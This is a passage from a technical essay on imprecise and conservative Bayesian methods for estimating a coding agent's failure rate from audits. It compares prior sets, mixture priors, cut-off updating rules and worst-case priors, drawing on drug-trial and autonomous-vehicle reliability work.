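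Walter also asks how large the first sample must be so that no later sample can push the width above a chosen limit. He calls this state "strong happiness". It is possible for failure rates because they cannot exceed 1, but for rare failures it requires a very large first sample. To keep the width below 0.001 even if every later session failed, the reviewers would need a first audit of nearly five million sessions.

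### Boat-shaped sets

With the reviewers' set, the range narrows no more when the observed rate falls in the middle of the prior interval than when it falls at the edge. Walter and Coolen designed a set that becomes especially narrow when the data agree closely with the priors and still widens when the two conflict.

Each prior can be drawn as a point on a diagram, with its imagined sessions, s, on the horizontal axis and its imagined failures, sy, on the vertical axis. The prior mean is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. An audit of n sessions that finds k failures moves every point n to the right and k up, so the set moves without changing shape. The range of posterior means is the range of slopes from the origin to the points in the moved set. Walter and Coolen, who use a slanted version of these axes, compare this range to the shadow the set would cast if a lamp were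 at the origin.

When each prior is plotted with its strength on the horizontal axis and its imagined failures on the vertical axis, the reviewers' set forms a wedge. The imagined failures run from 0.05 to 0.2 at a strength of 1,000, and from 1 to 4 at 20,000. The failure rate each prior implies is the slope of the line from the origin to its point. When the audit agrees with the priors, the wedge moves away from the origin along its own length, and the range of estimated rates narrows. When the audit finds too many failures, the wedge also moves upwards. Lines from the origin then cross the wedge at an angle, so the differences in strength between the priors add to the range.

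The boat-shaped set has a pointed bow at the lowest strength and a flat stern at the highest. Its sides curve outwards from the bow and then run almost parallel to a centre line. If the centre line has slope $y_c$, the imagined failures at strength s lie within

$$a\left(1-e^{-b(s-\underline{s})}\right)$$

of the central value $s y_c$. The parameter a controls the boat's width, and b controls how quickly it reaches that width.

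Before the audit, the highest and lowest estimated failure rates come from points partway along the sides of the boat-shaped set. Data that agree with the priors move the boat away from the point where the lines of equal failure rate meet. The points that give the highest and lowest estimates then shift towards the stern, the end farthest from that meeting point. The boat is much narrower there than a wedge with the same initial range. When the data conflict strongly with the priors, one end of the range comes from the bow and the other from the stern, much as in the wedge. In one of Walter and Coolen's examples, the priors centre on 0.5 and have strengths from 1 to 22. After 5 successes in 10 trials, the boat's range is about half as wide as that of the corresponding rectangular set.

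A boat-shaped set with the same range of means and strengths as the reviewers' original set has its centre line at $y_c$ = 0.000125, with a = 1.07 and b = 0.000108. After 5 failures in 40,000 sessions, an observed rate equal to $y_c$, its range for the failure rate is 0.00011 to 0.00014. The original set gives 0.0001 to 0.00015, so the boat-shaped set's range is about 38% narrower. After 5 failures in 5,000 sessions, the boat-shaped set gives 0.00026 to 0.00085, which is only about 6% narrower than the original set's range.

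The boat fits inside the original set, so it would give narrower ranges whatever its shape. The drawback is that it leaves out some reviewers' priors. At a strength of 1,000, it contains a single prior mean, 0.000125, so it excludes a reviewer who accepts the released estimate of 0.0001 but gives it a strength of only 1,000. At a strength of 20,000, it allows means from 0.00008 to 0.00017, which excludes the most optimistic and most pessimistic reviewers.

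Walter and Coolen don't settle how to derive the set's shape from people's opinions, but they suggest asking people about hypothetical data. Unless the answers support a boat-shaped set, the reviewers would be gaining precision by dropping views that some of them hold. A short audit also offers little chance to benefit from close agreement between the priors and the data, because 5,000 sessions at a rate of 0.000125 would contain 0.6 failures on average, and an audit can only find a whole number of failures.

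### How much the strength interval decides

A critic could say that the widening is an artefact of the reviewers' choice to use prior strengths from 1,000 to 20,000. With a different interval, the same audit would have produced a wider or narrower range, and the table shows by how much.

| Strengths in the set | Range after 1 failure | Range after 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 only | 0.00008 to 0.0002 | 0.00024 to 0.00036 |
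| 10,000 to 20,000 | 0.00008 to 0.0002 | 0.00024 to 0.00047 |
| 1,000 to 20,000 | 0.00008 to 0.0002 | 0.00024 to 0.00087 |
| 100 to 20,000 | 0.00008 to 0.0002 | 0.00024 to 0.00098 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.00006 to 0.0002 | 0.00010 to 0.00087 |

The critic is right that the data alone do not determine the width of the range. After five failures, the lowest strength fixes the upper end and the highest strength fixes the lower end. But the upper end cannot exceed the observed rate of 0.001, however weak the weakest prior, and the lower end cannot fall below 0.00005, however strong the strongest. Including weaker priors widens the range only when the observed rate is outside the prior interval, which is why the first four ranges after one failure are identical.

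A single prior also needs a strength, so using one does not avoid the choice. A strength of 20,000 gives the narrow range in the first row only by assuming that the sceptical reviewers are wrong about the tests. The strength interval shows their disagreement, and the reviewers can defend its limits with the track records of similar forecasts. However, anyone who picks the lowest strength after the audit can put the upper end of the range almost anywhere between 0.00036 and 0.001.

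Walter and Augustin suggest treating $\sqrt{\underline{s}\,\overline{s}}$ as the overall strength of the prior knowledge. This can help in choosing an interval, but it doesn't determine how wide the interval should be. An interval from 2,000 to 10,000 has the same overall strength as the reviewers' interval, about 4,500 sessions, but after five failures it gives a range of 0.00037 to 0.00077, about a third narrower than the reviewers' interval gives.

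The dependence on strength can also show the reviewers what they disagree about. Suppose the developer's main concern is whether the failure rate is above 0.0005. After five failures, a prior with a mean of 0.00005 gives a posterior mean above that level if its strength is less than about 5,600 sessions. For a prior mean of 0.0002, the limit is about 8,300 sessions. The reviewers can then largely set aside their original disagreement about the rate and ask whether the pre-release tests were worth more than 5,600 to 8,300 sessions of real use.

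A more serious difficulty, which Walter raises in his thesis, is that strength determines both how much weight the prior estimate receives and how much of the original disagreement about y remains after the audit. If every reviewer gave the pre-release evidence a strength of 1,000, the range after one failure would be 0.000175 to 0.0002. With a strength of 20,000, it would be 0.00008 to 0.0002, almost five times as wide. Greater trust in the pre-release evidence thus makes the estimate less precise, even when the audit result is consistent with that evidence. This happens because the strength applies to each reviewer's own estimate, so when it is greater, the audit changes each estimate less and more of the differences between them remain.

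The generalised Bayes rule treats every prior equally, which also affects the range. After five failures, the lower end comes from the prior under which the audit result was most surprising, and the upper end from the prior under which it was least surprising. Five or more failures were over 200 times as probable under the latter prior, but the rule does not use that difference.

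## Letting the data weigh or remove priors

After five failures in 5,000 sessions, the reviewers' full set of priors gives estimates from 0.00024 to 0.00087. The probability of exactly five failures was 0.017 under the weak, pessimistic prior that produces the upper estimate, about 65 times the 0.00026 under the strong, optimistic prior that produces the lower one. The audit is therefore evidence about the priors as well as the agent. Cattaneo objects in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning* that the generalised Bayes rule discards this evidence.

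### One prior that mixes trust and doubt

The most common remedy is to go back to a single prior, but to build it from two parts. One part takes the pre-release evidence seriously and the other mostly ignores it. If w is the initial weight on the informative part, and P₁(k) and P₂(k) are the probabilities that the two parts gave to the observed count, Bayes' rule changes the weight to

$$w' = \frac{w\,P_1(k)}{w\,P_1(k)+(1-w)\,P_2(k)}.$$

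Each part also updates in the usual way, and the new estimate is the average of the two posterior means with weights w′ and 1 − w′.

In drug trials, statisticians use such priors, called robust meta-analytic-predictive priors, to borrow data from earlier placebo groups. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2023) works through a trial for an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials with 179 placebo patients give an informative beta prior with a mean response rate of 0.26 and as much information as data from 43 patients. This prior gets a weight of 0.75, and a uniform prior gets 0.25. Suppose four of six new placebo patients respond. This result has a probability of 0.043 under the informative prior and 0.143 under the uniform prior, so the informative prior's weight drops to 0.475. The estimated response rate is 0.47, with a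 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.87. The informative prior alone would have given 0.31, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.44.

For the coding agent, suppose the informative part has a mean of 0.0001 and a strength of 20,000. The doubtful part has a strength of 1,000 and a mean of 0.001, the top of the tenfold interval that the reviewers fixed before the audit. Five failures were about 55 times as probable under the doubtful part as under the informative part. The posterior mean is 0.00028 for the informative part and 0.001 for the doubtful part.

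| Initial weight on the informative part | Weight after five failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.00099 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.00054 |

Unlike a single beta prior, the mixture reacts visibly to the conflict. Even when the informative part starts with a weight of 0.99, the mixture's 95% interval runs from about 0.00012 to 0.0017, compared with 0.0001 to 0.0005 for the informative part alone.

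The estimate is precise, but it nearly doubles between the last row and the first, and the reviewers dispute the weight. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the weight on the doubtful part as the degree of scepticism about the old data. A track record can help to set the weight. On GPT-5.4, 19 of 20 Deployment Simulation forecasts were within a factor of ten, which would suggest a weight of about 0.95 on the old data and an estimate of 0.0008. A reviewer who thinks that agents are harder to test than chat models can reasonably choose a lower weight.

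Putting a distribution over the weight does not help, because Neuenschwander and colleagues prove that only the distribution's mean affects the estimate. A reviewer who thinks the weight is equally likely to be anything from 0.8 to 1 gets the same estimate as one who is certain it is 0.9. They suggest choosing the weight from a short list, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. For the coding agent, every weight on that list gives an estimate between 0.0009 and 0.001. The estimate falls substantially only for people who began more than 90% sure of the pre-release evidence.

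Some methods set the weight from the data instead. *WOW* (2025) describes two. SAM needs a threshold for how large a difference between old and new data must be to matter to clinicians. EB-rMAP needs a threshold for a prior predictive p-value, much like the total in Evans and Moshonov's check. With either method, the reviewers would have to agree on a threshold rather than a weight.

### The choice of the doubtful part

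The choice of prior for the doubtful part matters as much as the weight, and one that works in a small drug trial can fail badly for rare failures. A uniform prior gave four responses in six patients a reasonable probability of 1/7. In an audit of 5,000 sessions, it makes every count from 0 to 5,000 equally likely, so it gives five failures a probability of only 0.0002. The informative part, though badly contradicted, gave them 0.0012. With an initial weight of 0.9 on the informative part, the audit would raise that weight to 0.98, even though the mixture was meant to protect against such a conflict, and the estimate would be 0.0003.

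The doubtful part should therefore concentrate on rates that somebody considers possible. A sceptic might instead keep the released estimate of 0.0001 and lower its strength to 1,000. Under that prior, five failures have a probability of 0.008, and mixing it in at a weight of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.00052, well below the 0.0009 in the table. Reviewers need to fix both parts before the audit, because centring the doubtful part on the observed rate would use the audit data twice.

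A power prior, another way to discount old evidence, raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1. For counts, this multiplies both the failures and the sessions by that power, so at a power of 0.05, 2 failures in 20,000 sessions become 0.1 in 1,000. If the analyst starts from a prior with almost no weight of its own, the result is the beta prior with y = 0.0001 and s = 1,000. The strengths the reviewers dispute, from 1,000 to 20,000, correspond to powers from 0.05 to 1. A power fixed in advance stays the same even when the deployment data conflict with the earlier data.

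### Keeping the weight imprecise

Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011), in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, also combine an informative and an uninformative model, but they refuse to settle on one weight. Each model is a set of priors with its own range of estimates. If the pre-release evidence counts as k₀ failures in n₀ sessions, the two ranges are

$$\left[\frac{k_0+k}{n_0+n+1},\ \frac{k_0+k+1}{n_0+n+1}\right]\quad\text{and}\quad\left[\frac{k}{n+1},\ \frac{k+1}{n+1}\right].$$

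The second is Walley's model with s = 1. The analyst averages the two models' lower ends, and separately their upper ends, with weight w on the informative model, and reports the lowest and highest results over all permitted values of w.

With k₀ = 2 and n₀ = 20,000, the audit's five failures give an informative range of 0.00028 to 0.00032 and an uninformative range of 0.0010 to 0.0012. If w can be anything from 0 to 1, the combined range is 0.00028 to 0.0012. This combined range always includes the observed rate, but the range from the reviewers' full set does not.

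This method corrects two faults in the reviewers' set. Trusting the tests more no longer makes the estimate less precise, because a larger n₀ narrows the informative range. The method also doesn't treat a clean audit as a conflict. In an audit of 5,000 sessions, no count agrees more closely with 2 failures in 20,000 than zero does, and a count of zero gives the narrowest range possible for this audit, 0 to 0.0002.

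However, Walley's model gives the same 0 to 0.0002 without any pre-release evidence. When w is unrestricted, prior evidence that agrees with the data doesn't change the range, and evidence that conflicts with them only widens it. A developer who had tested the agent thoroughly would get no narrower a range after a clean audit than one who hadn't tested it. Walter and colleagues therefore let the analyst restrict w. If the informative model must receive at least half the weight, a clean audit gives 0.00004 to 0.00016, and five failures give 0.00028 to 0.00076.

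Imprecise weighting doesn't really answer Cattaneo's objection, because the permitted weights don't depend on how well each model predicted the data. If w is unrestricted, the method amounts to merging the two sets of priors and updating them all by the generalised Bayes rule. Restricting w gives results that no single set of priors can reproduce. A Bayesian who began with equal weights would cut the weight on a badly contradicted model to almost nothing, while this method would still give it at least half. Keeping that much weight on the model is defensible if w expresses a policy, such as always giving the pre-release evidence some weight, but hard to defend if w expresses a belief about which model is right.

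### Removing the priors that predicted worst

Cattaneo's own remedy is to drop any prior whose prediction was too far below the best. In Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, the rule keeps a prior π only if

$$P_\pi(\text{data}) \;\ge\; \alpha\cdot\max_{\pi'} P_{\pi'}(\text{data}),$$

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1, and then updates the remaining priors as usual. He calls it the α-cut rule.

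The prior in the reviewers' set that best predicted five failures had a mean of 0.0002 and a strength of about 2,100, and gave them a probability of 0.019. A cut-off of 10% of that probability removes every prior that gave five failures a probability below 0.0019. This excludes the most optimistic prior at full strength and the developer's estimate of 0.0001 at 20,000 sessions. The developer's estimate stays in the set only if reviewers give it a weight of less than about 14,000 sessions. The range becomes 0.0003 to 0.00087, with the lower end about a fifth higher and the upper end unchanged.

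A 1% cut-off would remove nothing. A 50% cut-off would raise the lower end to 0.00042, and a 75% cut-off would raise it to 0.00056. Keeping only the best prior gives a single estimate of 0.00076. In *On Generalized Empirical Bayes Updating*, Augustin (2019) presents the cut-off as a compromise between keeping only the best prior and keeping them all. He considers the first overoptimistic, while the second lets very unlikely priors distort the conclusions.

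High cut-offs are risky because the best prediction may be best by luck. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) gives an example in which the estimate is 0.6 and a 90% cut-off leaves a set that excludes the true value. For a safety claim, the danger is greatest after a clean audit. After a clean audit of 5,000 sessions, a 10% cut-off would remove nothing from the reviewers' set, but a 75% cut-off would remove the most pessimistic priors and lower the upper estimate from 0.00016 to 0.00007. An audit of that size provides far too little evidence to justify this reduction.

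The rule's main advantage is that, unlike the generalised Bayes rule, it can narrow the range of estimates even when starting from complete ignorance. If the set contains every possible prior, a 10% cut-off gives a range of about 0.0003 to 0.0023 after the audit, almost the same as the exact 95% interval.

The cut-off also makes the estimate less sensitive to small errors in the records, which matters because no auditor can promise perfect detection. Cattaneo considers nine trials with seven reported successes. Walley's model with s = 1 gives a lower probability of 0.7 that the next trial succeeds if every report is correct. If reports have any positive probability of being wrong, that lower probability falls to 0. With a cut-off of 1%, it is 0.701 when reports are always correct and 0.704 when 1% of them are wrong.

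### What removal costs

*Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong*, by the philosopher Seamus Bradley, acknowledges that this kind of learning satisfies only a weaker form of coherence. What the reviewers conclude after the audit can differ from what they would have committed to beforehand. Before the audit, their set of priors implies that the estimate will be at least 0.00024 if five failures occur. Once five failures have occurred, the rule gives 0.0003. The reviewers would then accept bets that they had been unwilling to accept for the same outcome, and someone can sometimes combine such bets into a sure loss for them. The generalised Bayes rule avoids this but gives wider ranges. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), by Gong and Meng, proves that two other well-known updating rules always give ranges inside those of the generalised Bayes rule, and shows that both can lead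 to sure loss.

The result can also depend on the order of the data. Suppose the reviewers apply the 10% cut-off after each half of the audit. If all five failures occur in the first half, the lower end of the final range is 0.00041. If they all occur in the second half, it is 0.0003. Order is irrelevant under the binomial model, so the procedure alone causes the difference. Cattaneo solves this by carrying each prior's record of predictions forward with the set. The reviewers can achieve the same by returning to the original set each time and applying the cut-off once, to all the data.

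Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, criticise the rule more severely. They simulate bettors who watch tosses of a biased coin and use a cut-off of 75%. After three heads and one tail, their bettor gives heads a probability of at least 0.736 and tails at least 0.721, pays 0.6 for a bet on each, and so spends 1.2 to win 1. But this bettor applies the cut-off separately to each outcome. Cattaneo's rule removes priors once, based on the data, and every probability is then calculated from the same remaining set. The lower probabilities of heads and tails therefore never add up to more than 1, so this particular loss cannot occur.

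The same difference explains another result from Peden and colleagues. Their bettor begins in complete ignorance, puts the probability of heads between 0.75 and 1 after one head, and keeps that range after 200 heads in a row. Cattaneo's rule, applied once to all 200 tosses, would leave only biases above 0.9986. They also found that removing priors earned their bettors no more than keeping them all, and that a single uniform prior did at least as well. This finding is weak evidence against Cattaneo's version, and we can learn little from it about rare failures because the coin biases ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

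Their objection about single observations does apply to Cattaneo's rule. After one head, a 75% cut-off rules out a fair coin, although a fair coin produces heads half the time. A lower cut-off keeps the fair coin but still rules out a fair lottery with enough tickets after one draw. For the coding agent, a failure in the first session would remove almost every prior centred on a low failure rate if the set also contained a prior centred on a high one. The reviewers' narrow range of prior means limits this effect, but a set that represents complete ignorance has no such limit.

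### Comparing the answers

| Method | After no failures | After five failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.000008 to 0.00016 | 0.00024 to 0.00087 |
| Mixture, initial weight 0.9 | 0.00008 | 0.0009 |
| Mixtures, initial weights 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.00008 to 0.0001 | 0.00054 to 0.00099 |
| Imprecise weighting, any weight | 0 to 0.0002 | 0.00028 to 0.0012 |
| Imprecise weighting, at least half informative | 0.00004 to 0.00016 | 0.00028 to 0.00076 |
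| Full set with a 10% cut-off | 0.000008 to 0.00016 | 0.0003 to 0.00087 |

The methods start from different priors, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the updating rule. The mixture's estimate of 0.0009 is above the full set's range because the doubtful part of the mixture has a mean of 0.001, which no reviewer proposed as a best estimate. Adding that prior to the full set would raise the upper end of its range to 0.001.

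A modest cut-off changes little here. After the audit, the reviewers disagree mainly about the prior's strength, and five failures are too few to settle that. Among priors with a mean of 0.0001, one with a strength of 1,000 gave the audit result only about seven times the probability that one with a strength of 20,000 did. If the cut-off were strict enough to remove the stronger prior, the choice of cut-off would largely decide the dispute. A cut-off is more useful for excluding priors that predicted the audit very badly, such as one so strong and optimistic that it gave the result a thousandth of the best prior's probability. The reviewers could report the range with and without such priors.

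A precise mixture is enough when the reviewers agree on its two parts and every weight that anyone would defend leads to the same decision. If the developer will withdraw the agent when the estimated failure rate is above 0.0005, the mixture in the first table supports withdrawal for any initial weight below about 0.992, so only someone almost certain of the pre-release evidence could object. If the limit is 0.0008, the decision changes at a weight of about 0.95, and reviewers who began at 0.9 and 0.99 would reach opposite conclusions. They should then report the range across the disputed weights. This is again a set of priors, but the audit updates the weights of the two parts within each prior.

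## Finding the worst case from a few stated beliefs

Some reviewers cannot give a prior mean or strength. They might say only that they are 80% sure the coding agent's failure rate is at most 0.0001, and that no agent of this kind could fail less often than once in a million sessions. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only such statements. The analyst considers every prior consistent with them, whatever its shape, and looks for the one least favourable to a particular safety claim. If the claim holds under that prior, it holds under all the others.

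Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most 0.0005. An analyst might pick a beta prior that matches the reviewers' 80%, such as one equivalent to one imagined failure in about 16,100 sessions. That prior also gives the claim a 99.97% probability before the audit begins. But the reviewers' stated beliefs allow up to a 20% chance that the rate is above 0.0005. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that when failures are few or absent, the conclusions depend heavily on such added assumptions, which "risk dangerously unsound reasoning".

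### Why the worst prior has two points

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the worst case for any number of failures. Write ε for the goal (0.0001), θ for the confidence that the rate meets it (0.8), ℓ for the floor (0.000001) and u for the claimed bound (0.0005). If u is above ε, the lowest posterior probability that the rate is at most u is

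$$C=\frac{\theta\,L(p_1)}{\theta\,L(p_1)+(1-\theta)\,L(p_2)},\qquad L(p)=p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The worst prior puts probability θ on a single failure rate p₁, between the floor and the goal, and the remaining probability on another rate p₂, at or above the claimed bound. In work with sets of priors, C is called the lower probability of the claim.

To see why two points are enough, start with any prior that fits the beliefs and divide the rates into three bands: floor to goal, goal to claimed bound, and everything above the bound. Each band affects the posterior only through its total probability and its average value of L. Some single rate in the band has exactly that value of L, so one can gather the band's probability at that rate without changing the answer. This leaves three points. The middle one makes the claim true, but the reviewers never said that any probability lies there, so moving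 it above u lowers the confidence and breaks no stated belief. Two points remain. The last step is to slide p₁ to where L is smallest, so that an agent that meets its goal explains the data as badly as possible, and p₂ to where L is largest. (Strictly, p₂ is a hair above u, and the worst prior is a limit of priors that fit the beliefs.)

L rises with the failure rate up to the observed rate, k/n, and then falls. With no failures, L falls over the whole range, so p₁ is at the goal and p₂ is at the claimed bound, u. A failure usually moves p₁ down to the floor, because a nearly perfect agent is least likely to have failed. p₁ returns to the goal if the record is long enough, which takes about 46,500 sessions with one failure. If the observed rate is above u, p₂ moves up to the observed rate.

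If the claimed bound is below the goal, the guaranteed confidence is zero no matter how long the system runs without a failure, because all of the 80% probability could lie between the bound and the goal. Reviewers who state only a belief about 0.0001 can therefore never use this method to establish a bound of 0.00009.

### What one failure does

| Failures in 5,000 sessions | p₁ (80%) | p₂ (20%) | Guaranteed confidence | With the floor at 0.00001 |
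|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 | floor | 0.0005 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 2 | floor | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 5 | floor | 0.001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

Under the worst prior, the failure rate is either 0.0001 or 0.0005, with odds of 4 to 1 for the lower rate. The chance of an audit with no failures is 61% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one, so a clean audit is about 7 times as likely at the lower rate. This raises the odds for the lower rate to about 30 to 1, or a confidence of 0.97.

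After one failure, the worst prior describes an agent that either almost never fails or fails slightly more often than claimed. At a rate of one in a million, 5,000 sessions have a 0.5% chance of containing exactly one failure. At a rate of 0.0005, the chance is 21%. The observed failure is therefore about 41 times as likely at the higher rate, which outweighs the prior odds and leaves a confidence of 0.09 in the claim.

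Most of this drop in confidence comes from p₁ moving to the floor. If p₁ had stayed at 0.0001, the same failure would have lowered the confidence only to 0.86. The odds after one failure are nearly proportional to the floor, so raising the floor tenfold changes them from about 1:10 to nearly even. Each further failure multiplies the odds by roughly ℓ/u, which is 1/500 with the lower floor and 1/50 with the higher one. With a floor of zero, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it again.

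After a failure, assuming a higher floor on the agent's failure rate makes the safety claim easier to support, even though the assumption sounds pessimistic. The floor therefore needs evidence as much as the goal does. Zhao and colleagues derive theirs from mechanical faults, such as a tyre failing on a motorway, that would remain even if the driving software were perfect. For a coding agent, the floor would have to come from causes that better training cannot remove, perhaps ambiguous instructions from users.

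If the one failure came at the end of the 5,000 sessions, the developer would need about 11,500 more clean sessions to bring the confidence back to 0.97, or about 7,100 with the higher floor.

### Miles for autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues developed the theorem to reconsider a well-known RAND Corporation calculation of how far autonomous vehicles must drive to show that they are safe. American drivers had about 10.9 fatal events per billion miles in 2013. Applying the rule of three to miles gives RAND's result that a vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse.

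In the new analysis, the company aims for a rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and the floor is one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles. With no fatalities, the mileage needed for confidence c follows from the theorem:

$$n\approx\frac{1}{u-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

A company that is 90% sure that it has met its goal needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one that is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The two methods give the same figure when the prior confidence is just under 50%. For the coding agent's claim of 0.0005, the rule of three requires about 5,990 clean sessions and the theorem about 3,900. The reviewers' belief reduces the number of sessions needed, compared with the rule of three, only if their confidence is above about 63%.

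Stating a weak belief can require more evidence than stating none, because the Bayesian 95%, unlike RAND's, is a probability that the vehicle meets the bound. Someone who began by doubting that it does needs more evidence to reach 95%.

Fatalities reverse the advantage. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence, using the 90% prior confidence for the conservative method.

| Claimed limit per billion miles | Fatalities | Classical | Uniform prior | Conservative |
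|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 | 0 | 275 million | 275 million | 69 million |
| 4.12 | 1 | 243 million | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 8.72 | 43 | 4.97 billion | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

In the last two rows, the classical mileage is roughly the number of fatalities divided by the claimed rate. The observed rate at that mileage is about equal to the claimed rate, so the record cannot give 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. The uniform prior is therefore the fairer comparison. The conservative method still needs about three times as many miles as the uniform prior after one fatality and twelve times as many after 43. For the original claim of 10.9 fatalities per billion miles, the theorem implies that one fatality would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

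The reduction in the first row depends on the basis for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on separate safety systems, such as one that stops the vehicle, which are simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. For a coding agent, a permission system that blocks deletions outside the task folder could serve a similar purpose. Confidence in the language model alone would be harder to justify.

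### Caution that produces optimism

The worst prior depends on the claim as well as the data, so an analyst cannot reuse the worst prior for one claim when assessing another. Zhao and colleagues compare two quantities after a record without failures, the confidence that the failure rate is below a bound and the expected failure rate. They use the worst prior for each quantity to calculate the other. Both results are too optimistic, except at the one record length where the two worst priors coincide.

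For the coding agent, the highest expected failure rate that any prior fitting the beliefs can give after a clean audit is 0.000117. The prior that gives it puts 80% probability on a rate of 0.0001 and 20% on about 0.00032. Because this prior puts no probability above 0.0005, using it to assess the claim that the rate is at most 0.0005 would give complete confidence, while the beliefs guarantee only 0.97. Using the worst prior for that claim to calculate the expected rate causes a smaller error, giving 0.000113 instead of 0.000117.

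Discarding the test record and starting again after fixing a fault is another precaution that can backfire. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. In one example with a uniform prior, the target is a 99% chance that the next 46 uses all succeed. Reaching it takes 4,602 uses without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one of them fails. A developer who restarted after an early failure would stop after little more than half of those 9,229 uses.

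Salako and Muhammad also work out the worst case for this kind of claim. They keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior puts below 0.000001, between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and above 0.0001. The number of uses required then rises to 46,861 with no failures and 52,320 with one. So most of the uniform prior's apparent precision came from its shape within those intervals.

### Doubts about independence

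The theorem assumes that sessions fail independently. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a session fails if the previous one did. The assessor states how confident they are that outcomes cluster, and the search for the worst case covers both unknowns.

A clean record can then lower confidence. Suppose the coding agent's reviewers allow a 5% chance that outcomes cluster. The guaranteed confidence is 0.89 after 5,000 clean sessions, 0.68 after 20,000 and 0.10 after 50,000. In the worst case, the agent fails slightly more often than claimed, but its sessions are so closely linked that if one succeeds, all the others succeed too. A clean record of any length is equally likely for such an agent, whereas an agent with independent sessions and a failure rate of 0.0001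 has less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 sessions without a failure.

Perfectly linked sessions also stand in for more ordinary problems, such as Salako and Zhao's examples of test cases that happen to be easy and a checking procedure that misses failures. More clean sessions of the same kind cannot rule these out. A few failures can help because they show that the outcomes are not perfectly linked, and a long run of successes afterwards can bring the confidence close to 1. However, the guarantee stays at zero if the failures are isolated and the assessor's initial confidence in clustering was at least as great as the confidence in the goal.

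Confidence also stays high after a long clean record if the software might have no faults. With an 80% chance that the agent is faultless and the same 5% doubt, confidence would level off at 0.94. Salako and Zhao think simple protection software in nuclear plants could be faultless, but not the software in vehicles that rely on machine learning, and a coding agent is surely closer to the vehicles.

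### Evidence from an earlier version

Developers update agents often, and it is unclear how much the old version's record still counts after an update. Zhao and colleagues add to the original beliefs a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old. The worst prior then has three points. At the first, both versions just meet the goal. At the second, both have a failure rate equal to the claimed bound. The third has probability 1 − φ, with the old version's rate at the floor and the new version's at the bound.

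Suppose the 5,000 clean sessions came from the coding agent's previous version and nobody has audited the new one. If the reviewers are certain that the new version is no worse, they can treat the old sessions as if the new version had produced them, and the guaranteed confidence is again 0.97. It falls to 0.95 if they are 99% sure and to 0.79 if they are 90% sure.

At 90%, a longer clean record lowers the guarantee, which falls to 0.49 with 20,000 clean sessions from the old version. This happens because the longer record best fits the third point, where the old version is nearly perfect but the new version is unsafe. Zhao and colleagues call this stage "too good to be true".

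In the vehicle example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim for that version. The new version needs no further miles if φ is 1, about 19 million if φ is 0.99 and about 170 million if φ is 0.8. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch because the company had a direct belief, held with 90% confidence, that the old version met the goal. For the new version, it has only the comparison with the old one.

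A history of improvement does not by itself justify a high φ. Zhao and colleagues point out that reliability can improve over many updates and still drop with the latest one, and that a forecast based on the trend would not reflect the drop until the next failure. Running both versions of the coding agent on the same tasks would give better evidence.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, add a direct belief that the new situation also meets the goal. In their example, the same vehicle moves from winter to summer driving, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 clean summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter evidence grows. Their figures need checking before use, because with no winter evidence and 200 clean summer scenarios, they report a guaranteed confidence of 0.844, but a prior that satisfies all their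 stated beliefs gives 0.827.

Developers can also limit the harm while they collect new evidence by expanding deployment in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method for this by Bishop and colleagues, in which each stage without failures raises the guaranteed minimum chance of getting through the next period safely.

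### Are the worst cases too implausible to matter?

The worst prior gives the coding agent only two possible failure rates, exactly one in a million or just above one in 2,000, and nobody believes that. Salako and Muhammad accept that such priors are "degenerate", but say they were never meant to represent the assessor's beliefs. The assessor believes only the stated constraints, and the worst prior shows what those constraints still allow. Salako and Zhao add that an assessor who wants to dismiss the worst case needs further evidence against it.

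This reply works better when a claim passes than when it fails. A guaranteed confidence of 0.97 after a clean audit applies to everyone who accepts the reviewers' two beliefs and the binomial model, and no one can object that the analyst chose a favorable prior. After one failure, however, the confidence in the coding agent's claim ranges from 0.09 to 1 across the priors that fit the beliefs, because the reviewers' remaining 20% could lie entirely between 0.0001 and 0.0005. The 0.09 therefore means that the stated beliefs do not support the claim, but it is no reason to think the claim is probably false. Reporting it without the rest of the range invites that misreading.

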